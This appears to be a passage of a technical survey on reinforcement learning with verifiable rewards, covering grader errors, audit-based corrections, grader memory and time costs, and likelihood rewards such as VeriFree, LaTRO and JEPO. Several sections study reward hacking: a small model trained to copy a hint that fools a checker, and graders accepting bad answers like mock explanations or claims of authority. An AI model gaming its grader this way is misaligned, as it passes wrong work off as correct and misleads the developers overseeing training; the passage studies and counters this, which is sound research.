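The repairs so far require someone to have noticed how the grader fails. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the records of a training run alone can't show this. They compare two hypothetical cases with the same grader, starting policy and questions, where every accepted answer is correct in the first case but some are wrong in the second. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training and its records are identical. Any alarm based only on those records must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

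Warning signs can still be useful. A sudden fall in response length is suspicious because people know that a two-word response rarely solves a hard problem. That knowledge comes from outside the records, and the theorem shows only that some outside knowledge is necessary.

Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The policy gives a correct answer with probability *p<sub>G</sub>* and a wrong answer that the grader accepts with probability *p<sub>H</sub>*. They assume that the grader accepts all correct answers, so the total acceptance probability is *p* = *p<sub>G</sub>* + *p<sub>H</sub>*. Ordinary training moves the parameters along *g*, the gradient of *p*.

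The obvious correction is to move against the gradient of *p<sub>H</sub>*, which the audits make it possible to estimate. But correct and wrong answers depend on the same parameters, so this can suppress both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along *g*:

$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_H-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining component is orthogonal to *g*, so a small step along *u* leaves the acceptance probability *p* unchanged. Since *p* is the probability of an accepted error plus the probability of a correct answer, any decrease in the first is matched by an equal increase in the second.

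To test this, the team trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After plain GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

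Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses is still a lot of work. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, so if the grader accepted half of them, each step would need about 1,000 audits. People can't check that many. A stronger grader could, but any mistakes it shared with the first grader would remain. The digit task is also unusually easy to audit because there is one obvious way to cheat, so catching some copied hints probably teaches the policy to avoid the rest. A grader with hundreds of unrelated flaws would need far wider audit coverage. The theory also assumes that the audits are always right and that the grader never rejects a correct answer.

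### Whether robustness requires a large model

The small graders suggest that mathematics with short answers, at least, can be graded without a strong language model, although VeriFree's developers argued that grading requires one. The table combines two tests by Huang and colleagues. Precision and recall are for answers that the rules had rejected, which are the hard cases. The last column gives the average acceptance rate for their 13 kinds of bad answer.

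| Grader | Parameters | Precision | Recall | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 79% | 62% | 0.1% |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 90% | 86% | 7.7% |
| xVerify | 3 billion | 90% | 78% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 7 billion | 84% | 51% | 3.7% |

The smallest model in the table accepted the smallest share of bad answers. Qwen2.5-72B, which is 144 times as large, accepted 1.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is the same size but specialised in mathematics, accepted 12.0%. Within a family, larger models aren't reliably harder to fool either. Qwen2.5-14B never accepted a mock explanation, while Qwen2.5-32B accepted one on 16.6% of problems.

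The 3-billion-parameter xVerify has much better recall than the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Outside mathematics, xVerify looks weaker. In the benchmark comparison by Zhao, Shi and Shi, an 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.0%, while GPT-5.4 Mini with a standard prompt averaged 91.0%.

Tools can partly make up for a grader's smaller size. On the three benchmarks where the comparison has results for both, a 4-billion-parameter grader that can run calculations averaged 92.7%, while CompassVerifier, which has 32 billion parameters and no tools, averaged 88.9%. A developer may therefore need a larger model, or one with tools, to judge complicated answers correctly, but there is little evidence that a larger model is needed to reject empty answers.

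### Memory

VeriFree's developers also complained that the grader has to stay in memory. Rough arithmetic shows how much this matters for graders of different sizes.

A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. In a common setup, training a policy with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, or 128 GB. If each GPU also keeps its own copy of the policy for generating responses, at 2 bytes per parameter, the copies take another 128 GB. This leaves 384 GB for everything else.

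A grader needs room for its weights and for a cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache takes about 29 kilobytes per token for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 57 for one with 7 billion, and at most 74 for GPT-OSS-120B. The estimates below are for one copy of the grader handling 256 calls at once, each 1,000 tokens long:

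| Grader | Weights | Cache | Total | Share of the 384 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 GB | 7 GB | 10 GB | 3% |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 15 GB | 29 GB | 8% |
| 120 billion, 2 bytes each | 240 GB | 19 GB | 259 GB | 67% |
| 120 billion, half a byte each | 60 GB | 19 GB | 79 GB | 21% |

The last row is realistic for GPT-OSS-120B because OpenAI distributes most of the model's parameters in a compressed format that takes about half a byte each. The model uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests, but all its parameters have to be in memory.

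The complaint is therefore fair for a large grader on a single machine, but weak for a small one. It also matters less in large projects. Aggarwal and colleagues trained on 64 H200 GPUs with about 9,000 GB of memory in total, and even the uncompressed grader would take up less than 3% of that.

Developers can reduce the memory needed by having the grader and the policy share GPUs. Huang and colleagues load the grader when there are answers to judge and move it off the GPUs when it is idle, which frees memory for the policy during the rest of the step. However, the policy has to wait while the grader runs.

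The grader can instead run on a separate server, which several training runs can share. The server can start judging the first responses while the policy is still generating the others, but its GPUs may sit idle for part of each step. For the machine above, a server for the 120-billion-parameter grader would need four more GPUs at 2 bytes per parameter. At half a byte per parameter, it would need one GPU with a slightly smaller cache, or two to leave more memory free. These options would increase the number of GPUs by 12.5% to 50%.

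### Time

In their best DeepScaleR run, Huang and colleagues used a grader with only 1.5 billion parameters, yet it lengthened training by 25.7%. Their runs took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs, so the grader added roughly 15 to 18 hours, even though it was less than a quarter of the size of the policy and checked only the answers that the rules had rejected. The grader is slow because it writes out its reasoning one token at a time.

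A likelihood reward avoids this step because the reference answer already exists, so the model can compute the probabilities of all the answer's tokens in one pass. In *NOVER*, computing the rewards took about 5% of total training time, and generating the policy's responses took most of the rest. Huang and colleagues' grader added 25.7% to training time, making it about 20% of the total. The two runs differed in hardware, response length and training method, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide.

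*NOVER* also needs almost no extra memory. It scores the reference answer with a slowly updated version of the policy, which shares all its weights with the current policy except for a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The adapter is about 0.4% of the model's size, or about 56 MB for a 7-billion-parameter policy at 2 bytes per parameter. A separate frozen copy of the policy would need 14 GB, as much as the weights of a 7-billion-parameter grader.

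Replacing a grader with a likelihood reward saves time mostly because no grader has to write text, but a discriminative grader saves most of that time too. xVerify, for example, reads the question, the reference and the final answer, then outputs a single word. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 3-billion-parameter grader needs about 1.8 trillion operations for a 300-token prompt. A likelihood reward requires the policy itself to process the whole reasoning trace. For an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 2,000-token trace, this takes about 32 trillion operations, or 18 times as many, unless the software can reuse work from another stage of training. By this estimate, a likelihood reward saves time compared with a grader that writes out its reasoning, but may save none compared with one that gives a one-word verdict.

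## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of the reference answer

Zhou and colleagues derived VeriFree from the standard objective, in which a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1. In VeriFree, the policy writes a reasoning trace, and its reward is the probability that it would then give the reference answer. No rule or grader checks the policy's own answer. The researchers compared VeriFree with training that used General-Verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter grader.

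### One training step

The reference answer to the earlier pump question is "3 hours". The policy writes a trace, and VeriFree cuts the text where the policy would state its final answer and inserts "3 hours" instead.

The policy then processes the question, the trace and the inserted answer in a single forward pass, which gives the probability of each inserted token given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, which is used as the reward. If the policy gives "3" a probability of 0.84, and "hours" a probability of 0.95 after "3", the reward is 0.84 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the probability of everything else the policy might have written, including wrong numbers and the equivalent answer "180 minutes".

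The policy writes the trace without access to the reference answer. It can raise its reward only by writing a trace that makes "3 hours" a likely continuation, and solving the problem correctly is one way to do that.

### From the checker's verdict to a probability

The derivation begins with the average reward over all traces and answers, as in the first section. Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct, the reference answer *y\**. The checker's reward is then 1 if *y* = *y\** and 0 otherwise, and the average over answers can be written as a sum:

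$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer, so the sum equals that answer's probability. If a policy gives "3 hours" a probability of 0.8 after some trace and samples many answers from there, it would earn an average reward of 0.8 from an exact-match checker. VeriFree calculates this average instead of estimating it from samples.

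The whole argument depends on there being one correct string. Suppose another trace works in minutes throughout, and the policy afterwards gives "180 minutes" a probability of 0.70 and "3 hours" 0.25. A checker that recognised both answers would give an average reward of 0.95, but VeriFree gives 0.25. Exact matching is even stricter than the better rule-based verifiers. Gupta and Joshi therefore see VeriFree as a trade, in which the developer gets rid of a grader's wrongful acceptances and takes on the wrongful rejections of exact matching. (Adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly in a test on mathematics.)

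### The trace term and the answer term

Unlike a checker's verdict, VeriFree's reward is one of the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the parameters change. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns this into an average over sampled traces:

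$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{trace term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big)\Big]$$

The trace term is ordinary reinforcement learning with a probability as the reward. It makes a trace more likely in proportion to that probability.

The answer term makes the reference answer more likely after the trace. It works like supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, except that the reward sets the weight of each example. Zhou and colleagues illustrate why the weight matters with a trace that miscounts some apples and concludes that there are 7, when the reference answer is 6. Training the policy to write "6" after that trace would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this example very little weight because the policy assigns "6" a very low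 probability after the trace. Some other likelihood methods, including JEPO, give every answer the same weight, however bad the trace.

When the answer is a single token, the answer term raises that token's score (the number that the network turns into a probability) in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's current probability. This product is 0.16 at *p* = 0.8, 0.09 at *p* = 0.1, and only 0.001 at *p* = 0.001, so the policy learns the answer mostly from traces that already make it fairly likely.

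The same weighting makes both terms close to zero when the reference answer is improbable after every trace, so the policy learns very little. Long answers nearly always have this problem because their probability is a product of many numbers below 1. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that VeriFree makes no progress on long answers.

### Less noise in the reward

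A checker scores an answer sampled from the policy, so the same reasoning trace can get different rewards. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.8 after some trace, the checker returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the reward has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. VeriFree uses the probability itself as the reward, so the trace gets 0.8 every time and the variance is zero.

Traces also differ in quality, and no method can remove that variation without losing the signal. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four traces, and the reference answer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 after them. With *p* again as the probability of the reference answer, the variance of the checker's reward *R* splits into two parts:

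$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R)}_{0.240}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{0.145}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z(p)}_{0.095}$$

Sampling answers contributes 0.145 to the total, and real differences between the traces contribute 0.095. VeriFree removes the part that comes from sampling, which is 60% of the total.

Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the gradient, which is what training uses. For a given trace, the checker's estimate of the gradient is zero if the sampled answer differs from the reference. If the answer matches, the estimate is the sum of the trace term and the answer term. A match has probability *p*, so the average estimate is *p* times that sum, which is exactly VeriFree's estimate. Replacing a random quantity with its average (Rao-Blackwellization) can't increase its variance, so VeriFree's estimate has the same mean as the checker's and equal or lower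 variance.

The theorem doesn't specify how much lower the variance is. Many traces end with a sentence such as "so the pump takes 3 hours", after which the answer is almost certain. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.99, sampling the answer adds a variance of only 0.0099, so VeriFree can remove little. The benefit is greatest near 0.5, when the policy's probability after the trace is split between two answers or between two ways of writing the same answer.

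During training of the largest policy, the average probability of the reference answer ranged from about 0.15 to 0.40. An average of 0.40 could mean that every trace gives the reference an intermediate probability, or that 40% of traces give it a probability near 1 and the rest near 0. In the second case, an exact-match checker would have worked almost as well.

A developer with an exact-match checker could also reduce the noise by sampling several answers after each trace and averaging the verdicts. With ten answers, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.016. VeriFree gets the same result as averaging over an unlimited number of answers, with one forward pass.

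### Comparing four traces

The plain gradient still has the weakness of the basic update in the first section. Every reward is positive, so training makes every sampled trace more likely, including the bad ones. VeriFree therefore samples a group of G traces for each question and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

This leave-one-out advantage replaces the raw reward in the trace term. With the same four traces as above:

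| Trace | Probability of the reference | Average of the other three | Advantage (trace term) | Weight (answer term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.33 | +0.27 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.1 |

Training makes A and B more likely, with A getting twice the push that B gets, and makes C and D less likely.

An exact-match checker would judge one sampled answer per trace. The most common outcome, at 39%, is that it accepts A's and B's answers and rejects C's and D's. A and B then get the same advantage, +0.67, although A's trace is better. In about 6% of cases, the checker rejects all four answers and the policy learns nothing from the group. In about 4%, it rejects A's answer but accepts C's or D's, and training pushes the policy towards a bad trace and away from the best one.

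The answer term keeps its original weight, which is always positive, so training on trace C makes the trace less likely but still makes "3 hours" slightly more likely given that trace. Subtracting a baseline in the trace term doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π(z | x) averages to zero over traces sampled from the policy. The reference answer comes from the dataset instead, so the same subtraction in the answer term would change the objective.

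When Zhou and colleagues removed the leave-one-out comparison from a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the policy stopped improving early, and its final accuracy was more than 3% lower.

Unlike GRPO, VeriFree does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If a question is so hard that the reference answer has a probability of 0.02 after the best trace and 0.01 after the others, the best trace's advantage is only +0.01. This ranks the traces correctly, but the update is too small to change the policy much. VeriFree's signal is still better than an exact-match checker's, because usually no sampled answer in such a group would pass the checker.

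### Where to cut the text

The cut between the trace and the answer can make training unstable. The tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, often merges neighbouring characters into one token, so the same text can produce different token sequences depending on where it is split.

VeriFree's prompt asks the policy to put its final answer after an `<answer>` tag. Cutting the trace right after this tag can split a token, because the policy may have written the closing bracket and the next character as a single token. When the program converts the shortened text back into tokens, the trace ends with a lone bracket token, which the policy never wrote.

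This causes two problems. The trace term adjusts the probability of a token that the policy didn't sample, although the derivation assumes the policy sampled the whole trace. The policy also has to predict the reference answer after a sequence of tokens it rarely sees, so the probability used as the reward may be wrong.

Language models handle such cuts badly. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), the prompt ends partway through a word, at "Hello, worl", and GPT-2's most likely next token turns this into "Hello, worlwide". *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) tested several model families and found that larger models were often at least as sensitive to these cuts as smaller ones.

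Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by cutting the text one character earlier, between the "r" of "answer" and the closing bracket. Standard vocabularies have no token that contains "r" followed by that bracket, so no token can span the cut. The bracket then belongs to the inserted answer, and the trace keeps exactly the tokens the policy wrote. The developer can also set the sampling software to stop there, which avoids generating an answer that VeriFree would discard.

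*SuperBPE* (2025) describes the general principle that no token can cross a point where the tokenizer always splits the text before forming tokens. A new special token could also mark the boundary, but Zhou's team feared that this would hurt performance because the base model would never have seen the token in pretraining. Software that completes users' prompts can't choose where the user stops typing, so it needs more elaborate repairs, such as backing up by a token and generating again.

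With the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, moving the cut by one character, to after the full tag, made training unstable and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the tokens change but the text stays the same. They computed an update from a batch of responses, split some tokens in two, and computed the update again. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model learning three-digit addition, splitting one random token in each response moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch. Splitting the last token that could be split, the closest match to VeriFree's cut, moved it 0.433 times as far.

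Those responses were only about 25 tokens long, while VeriFree's traces are hundreds of tokens long, so one bad token should matter less. A longer experiment also found no clear harm to accuracy. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of policies on a fixed set of responses to school arithmetic problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one policy in each pair. The policy with the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, but its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

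VeriFree is probably more sensitive because a bad cut can distort its rewards. The cut comes immediately before the text whose probability is the reward, so a bad one can affect the reward of every trace in every batch. Dong and Qin, by contrast, changed only the tokens and kept the reward of every response fixed.

### Results against a grader

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the set of about 61,000 short-answer questions mentioned in the first section. They had selected these questions from Ma and colleagues' web collection, using Qwen2.5-72B to filter out poor ones. Each step used 16 questions, with eight traces for each. The two smaller models trained for about 4,000 steps, or roughly one pass through the data, and the largest for about 3,000.

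The comparison runs used General-Verifier as the grader and a version of GRPO that also leaves out division by the standard deviation. They kept two deductions from Ma and colleagues that VeriFree doesn't need, one for a missing answer box and one for answers of the wrong length.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions from 14 subject groups, and SuperGPQA has about 26,000 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. The mathematics column is the average of six benchmarks:

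| Policy | Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | none | 33.3 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| | grader | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| | VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 39.8 |
| 4 billion | none | 47.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 45.1 |
| | grader | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| | VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 8 billion | none | 59.8 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
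| | grader | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| | VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 57.6 |

Both methods improve the base models a great deal, and their results differ little. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree has no lead at 1.7 billion parameters and a 1.3-point lead at 8 billion. With 12,000 questions, that gap is slightly larger than we would expect from the choice of questions alone. But Zhou's team reports no repeated training runs, so a second run with the same settings might have closed or widened the gap.

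At 8 billion parameters, VeriFree's largest gains over the grader on MMLU-Pro were in computer science (7.6 points) and mathematics (3.5 points). Rules can already check many answers in these subjects, so VeriFree's lead doesn't come mainly from the fields it was meant to extend reinforcement learning to. At all three model sizes, VeriFree did slightly better than the grader in law and slightly worse in health.

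GPQA Diamond is too small to separate the methods. In the main results, the 8-billion-parameter VeriFree policy led the policy trained with the grader by 0.5 points. In a later test with what should be the same settings, it led by 7.6 points. When the team allowed longer responses, the policy trained with the grader was 1 point ahead. VeriFree's 6-point deficit at the smallest size may therefore also be noise.

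The mathematics scores also vary widely between benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with VeriFree scored 25.2% on the 2024 AIME, against 17.8% for the model trained with the grader. On Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, VeriFree scored 30.5% against the other model's 39.0%, and the untrained model scored 38.2%. When the team sampled four responses to each Minerva problem, the gap between the two methods shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8, while VeriFree kept its lead on AIME.

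VeriFree also reached a given accuracy on MMLU-Pro in fewer steps at 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance. That may well be right, but the two rewards also had different averages, because the grader accepted equivalent answers, made mistakes, and applied the deductions for format and length.

A cleaner comparison comes from mathematics, where the team trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on about 12,000 problems with either a rule-based verifier or VeriFree:

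| Benchmark | Rule-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| AMC | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.6 |

The two are nearly equal, as the derivation predicts when most questions have one standard way to write the answer. The lower variance did not clearly improve final accuracy here. The training data had a much larger effect. VeriFree scored 42.7% on Minerva after training on these problems, but 25.4% after training on the web questions.

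Nearly all of these policies are Qwen models. The one model derived from Llama 3, which has 3 billion parameters, also scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro when trained with VeriFree than when trained with the grader (36.2% against 35.5%).

VeriFree's scores also match those of Qwen3's own finished models when responses are limited to 8,192 tokens, but that limit holds back Qwen3's thinking mode, which writes long reasoning traces. Under it, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 66.9% on MMLU-Pro in thinking mode, and VeriFree scored 67.2%. On GPQA Diamond, raising the limit to about 32,000 tokens lifted the thinking mode from 36.4% to 58.6%, while VeriFree scored 43.9% with the higher limit. The thinking mode also had a longer training process that included examples from stronger models, so one wouldn't expect VeriFree to equal it.

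### What multiple-choice tests miss

MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and GPQA Diamond are all multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues chose this format because a program can check a letter without a grader. The format makes the scores reliable, but it also hides the weakness one would expect from the derivation.

VeriFree rewards one wording of each answer. A policy might learn to prefer traces that lead to the reference's usual wording, or do poorly on questions where several wordings are equally natural. Neither habit would lower its score on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter such as "E". Such a test also gives the policy options it didn't have in training, so it can rule some out or notice that its own result isn't listed.

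The mathematics benchmarks require a written answer, but it is usually a number or a formula. None of the main tests requires a sentence about a diagnosis or a legal rule, and the training answers were also short. The reference answer to a question about hazard labels, "Class 6", takes only a few tokens, while an explanation of why a substance belongs in that class would take more.

### Why the comparison doesn't test reward hacking

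The risk of reward hacking was one of the three reasons for dropping the grader, but the experiments provide little evidence about it. The policies trained with General-Verifier improved at every size and finished close to VeriFree, so they showed no visible collapse that VeriFree could have prevented.

Hacking was also less likely because each step produced only 128 responses. At the rate seen in Lyu and colleagues' starting policy, a policy would write one of their 14 bad answers about every 72 steps, compared with about once per step in Huang and colleagues' much larger batches. The deduction for a missing answer box would also penalize some of those answers, so General-Verifier probably received very few that could fool it.

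VeriFree rules out the exploits from the earlier sections because it discards the policy's answer and inserts the reference answer in its place. The policy therefore gains nothing by answering with an opening brace or a claim of authority. If the policy writes only "Thought process:" as its trace, its reward is the probability that it gives the reference answer without any reasoning.

With an empty reasoning trace, the probability of the reference answer is usually close to zero on a hard question, but it may be high on an easy one, where the empty trace then gets nearly as much reward as a careful solution. Some text might also make the reference answer more likely without helping to solve the problem. In the 8-billion-parameter run, Zhou and colleagues found that the average probability of the reference answer rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro (correlation 0.82). The reward still tracked the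 intended skill in that run, but any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, and Huang and colleagues' grader also seemed reliable for its first 450 iterations.

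## Other ways to turn likelihood into a reward

VeriFree's reward is the probability of the whole reference answer, so it is close to zero when the answer is long or the question is hard. Other methods also insert the reference answer after the trace but use the resulting probabilities differently, and the earliest of these methods take a logarithm.

### The trace as a hidden variable

A dataset of questions and reference answers doesn't record the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call such a missing step a latent variable. The probability that the policy gives the reference answer is then an average over all the traces it might write. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of an answer's probability, and the matching goal here is

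$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Sampled traces can't give an unbiased estimate of this gradient, because the average is inside the logarithm. Jensen's inequality offers a way round. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

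Sampling can estimate the right-hand side, and raising it raises a lower bound on the quantity of interest. In the previous section's example, the reference answer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 after four equally likely traces. The average probability is 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.92, while the average of the four logarithms is −1.33. The two sides are equal only if the reference answer has the same probability after every trace.

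The logarithm also changes which traces matter most. If a trace lowers the probability of the reference answer from 0.1 to 0.001, its log reward falls by 4.6, but if it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the log reward rises by only 2.1. VeriFree's reward would fall by 0.099 in the first case and rise by 0.7 in the second. A policy trained on log-probability therefore learns mainly to avoid traces that make the reference answer very improbable.

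Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, trained policies this way with a method called LaTRO. Its reward for a trace is

$$r(z)=\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the policy before training. The second part penalizes traces that the starting policy would have found unlikely. With β = 1, the average reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference answer after traces from the starting policy, though the experiments used 0.05 and 0.25. LaTRO samples 16 traces per question and compares each reward with the average of the others, as VeriFree does. It also has an answer term, which makes the reference answer more likely after every trace, always with a weight of 1.

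The main test was GSM8K, the school arithmetic set:

| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9% | 75.8% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 57.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.1% |

The fine-tuned models had learned from the dataset's worked solutions, while LaTRO used only the final answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, LaTRO's average gain over the untrained models was 1 point. Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both kinds of training, so all the trained scores are probably a little too high. They also didn't compare LaTRO with ordinary RLVR, although a simple rule can check GSM8K's numerical answers, so the results don't show whether LaTRO is as good.

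### JEPO's group estimate

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, did compare log-probability with a checker. Their method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), starts from the same inequality but brings the two sides closer together. It samples *n* traces, averages the probabilities within the group, and only then takes the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big],\qquad p_i=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)$$

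With *n* = 1 this is the original bound. As *n* grows, it approaches the true log-probability. The gradient estimate for a group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac1n\sum_{j}p_j-\log\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x)\;+\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac1n\sum_i p_i$$

The term in brackets is the trace's advantage, which is how much the trace raises the logarithm of the group's average. Without trace A, the average in the example would be 0.27 instead of 0.4, so A's advantage is log(0.4/0.27) ≈ +0.41. Without trace C, the average would be 0.5, so C's advantage is −0.22.

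The last part is the answer term. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\frac1n\sum_i p_i=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i$$

so each trace's weight is its share of the group's total probability. The table compares the original bound with the group version for the same four traces. All the figures include the averaging over the group.

| Trace | Probability of the reference | Advantage, original | Advantage, group | Answer weight, original | Answer weight, group |
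|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.37 | +0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.27 | +0.18 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In a large group, this estimate approaches the gradient of log *P*, where *P* is the average probability of the reference answer. VeriFree follows the gradient of *P* itself. The gradient of log *P* equals the gradient of *P* divided by *P*, so for any one question the two methods update the model in nearly the same direction, but JEPO gives more weight to difficult questions. Its update is 2.5 times as large as VeriFree's when *P* is 0.4 and 100 times as large when *P* is 0.01. In practice the difference in the trace term is smaller, because JEPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to between −1 and 1.

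Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, sampling four traces per question. For comparison, they also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward from SymPy, a program that can test whether two formulas are equal. On the training questions, the SymPy run did best for a given distance from the starting policy, followed by the group version of JEPO and then the original bound. On test questions, the group version roughly matched the SymPy run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the group version reached about 70%, slightly more than the SymPy run.

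They next trained the larger model on about 22,000 problems from Numina, a mathematics collection. SymPy can't check at least 40% of the answers, such as a statement that an inequality holds for every real number. JEPO improved more slowly than the checker run when SymPy alone scored the test. It did slightly better when a language model could also accept answers that SymPy had rejected. A combined method did well on both scores. It used the checker's reward whenever at least one answer in the group passed, and JEPO when none did. This is attractive because the policy would otherwise learn nothing from a group with no accepted answers.

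In the last dataset, each reference answer was an entire proof. At both model sizes, policies trained with JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher probability than policies trained with supervised fine-tuning did. Tang's team didn't grade any proofs that the policies wrote, so it's unclear whether JEPO led to better ones.

### Writing "6" after reasoning that reached 7

Zhou and colleagues object to the answer term in both methods. In the previous section's apples example, LaTRO and the original form of JEPO train the policy with full weight to write "6" after a trace that reached 7.

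If the policy gives "6" a probability of 0.001 at that point, this push is a thousand times stronger than under VeriFree, which weights it by that probability. LaTRO and JEPO also make the bad trace itself less likely. Zhou's team hypothesizes that training on such mismatches encourages poor reasoning.

The group version of JEPO avoids the problem when some of the traces are good. If three of the four traces give "6" a probability of 0.9, the bad trace gets only 0.04% of the weight. But the weights always add up to 1, so if all four traces reach 7, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the policy again learns to write "6" after them. The problem therefore arises mostly on difficult questions, which are also where JEPO's larger updates should help.

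Tang's team found some evidence for the objection when they multiplied the answer term by an adjustable factor. On MATH, the best values were between 0 and 0.01. They suspect that a larger factor leads the policy to memorize the reference answer regardless of the trace. On proofs, however, a factor of about 1 worked best, and progress stalled at a worse level when they removed the term. They suggest that a trace written before a proof is only an outline, so the policy still has to learn how to write out the proof.

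Zhou and colleagues also write that methods of this kind consistently did worse than a checker in Tang's experiments. That is true of the training reward on MATH, but the group version did not consistently do worse on test questions.

The later methods sidestep the dispute by having no answer term. They use the reference answer only to score the trace.

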